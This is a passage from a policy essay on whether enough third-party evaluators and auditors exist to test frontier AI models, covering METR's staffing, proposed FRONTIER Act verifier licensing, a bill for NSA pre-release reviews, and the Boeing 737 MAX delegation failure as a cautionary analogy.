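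Evaluators' capacity will therefore matter more as developers give them more access. If all six signatories of the White House Accord wanted a team from METR as large as the one it has inside Anthropic, METR would need 36 people, more than 70% of its current staff, and would have few left for its own research. The FRONTIER Act would also make capacity matter more, because it would give auditors and verifiers a legal right to the unredacted records, staff and systems they reasonably need.

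No one can yet do everything a full audit would require. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They think the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as they move from single models to systems of many agents. More staff and better access would help researchers work on these problems, but lawmakers can't safely assume that they will be solved by the time a law takes effect.

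### Where more evaluators could come from

New non-profits would probably add the most trusted capacity, but slowly. They need people who understand both frontier models and a particular danger, and at first they may hire them from one another. Splitting one group of 20 people into two groups of ten can give developers more choice without increasing the amount of testing.

Consultancies such as Accenture can assign staff to a project much faster, and compliance audits suit them because they already examine records, interview employees and check internal controls. The FRONTIER Act would let a compliance auditor bring in technical experts on frontier safety, and would let a licensed verifier subcontract parts of an assessment while staying responsible for the whole. A consulting firm could then do the interviews and pay SecureBio for the biology. That would use SecureBio's time better, but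 five consulting firms that subcontracted to SecureBio would all rely on the same team of virologists.

Government institutes could also do more of the testing. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes his American AI Security Act, which would make developers give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to test each model, extendable by another 30. An executive order in June set up only voluntary reviews. The bill would let developers release a model if the government didn't finish its review in time, so an understaffed agency might delay models without properly testing them.

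Brundage and colleagues point out that governments also struggle to match private salaries and keep specialists. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes, one in 2018 and one in 2019, that killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. An AI agency with a legal duty to test but too few experts might end up relying on developers in the same way.

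Brundage and colleagues propose that private organisations do most audits, while governments set the standards and punish bad work. They suggest several grades of accreditation with endorsements for particular specialities, so that a biosecurity group could qualify to test for biological risks without showing that it could audit a company's finances or management. They also want a separate body to inspect the auditors, as in accounting. But accounting inspectors have repeatedly found auditors following checklists in ways that risk missing deeper problems, and a rapid expansion of AI auditing could easily lead to more audits of this kind.

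Fathom (2026), which helped draft the FRONTIER Act, expects competition between licensed verifiers to improve their methods. Under the bill, the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work didn't hold up in practice. But the bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Such incidents should be rare even if verifiers are careless, so a bad verifier could keep a clean record for years. The government could also revoke a licence because a verifier's methods had become obsolete. Officials could do that before a disaster, but only if they employed people who could recognise an obsolete method, and those people are in demand elsewhere.

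The bill is meant to avoid requiring assessments before anyone can perform them. The largest developers would not have to retain a verifier until a year after the government first licensed one "with capacity to accept an engagement". But a single verifier with room for one client would start the one-year countdown for all of them. Congress's auditors would report annually on the state of the market, so lawmakers should hear about a shortage, though perhaps not before the deadline.
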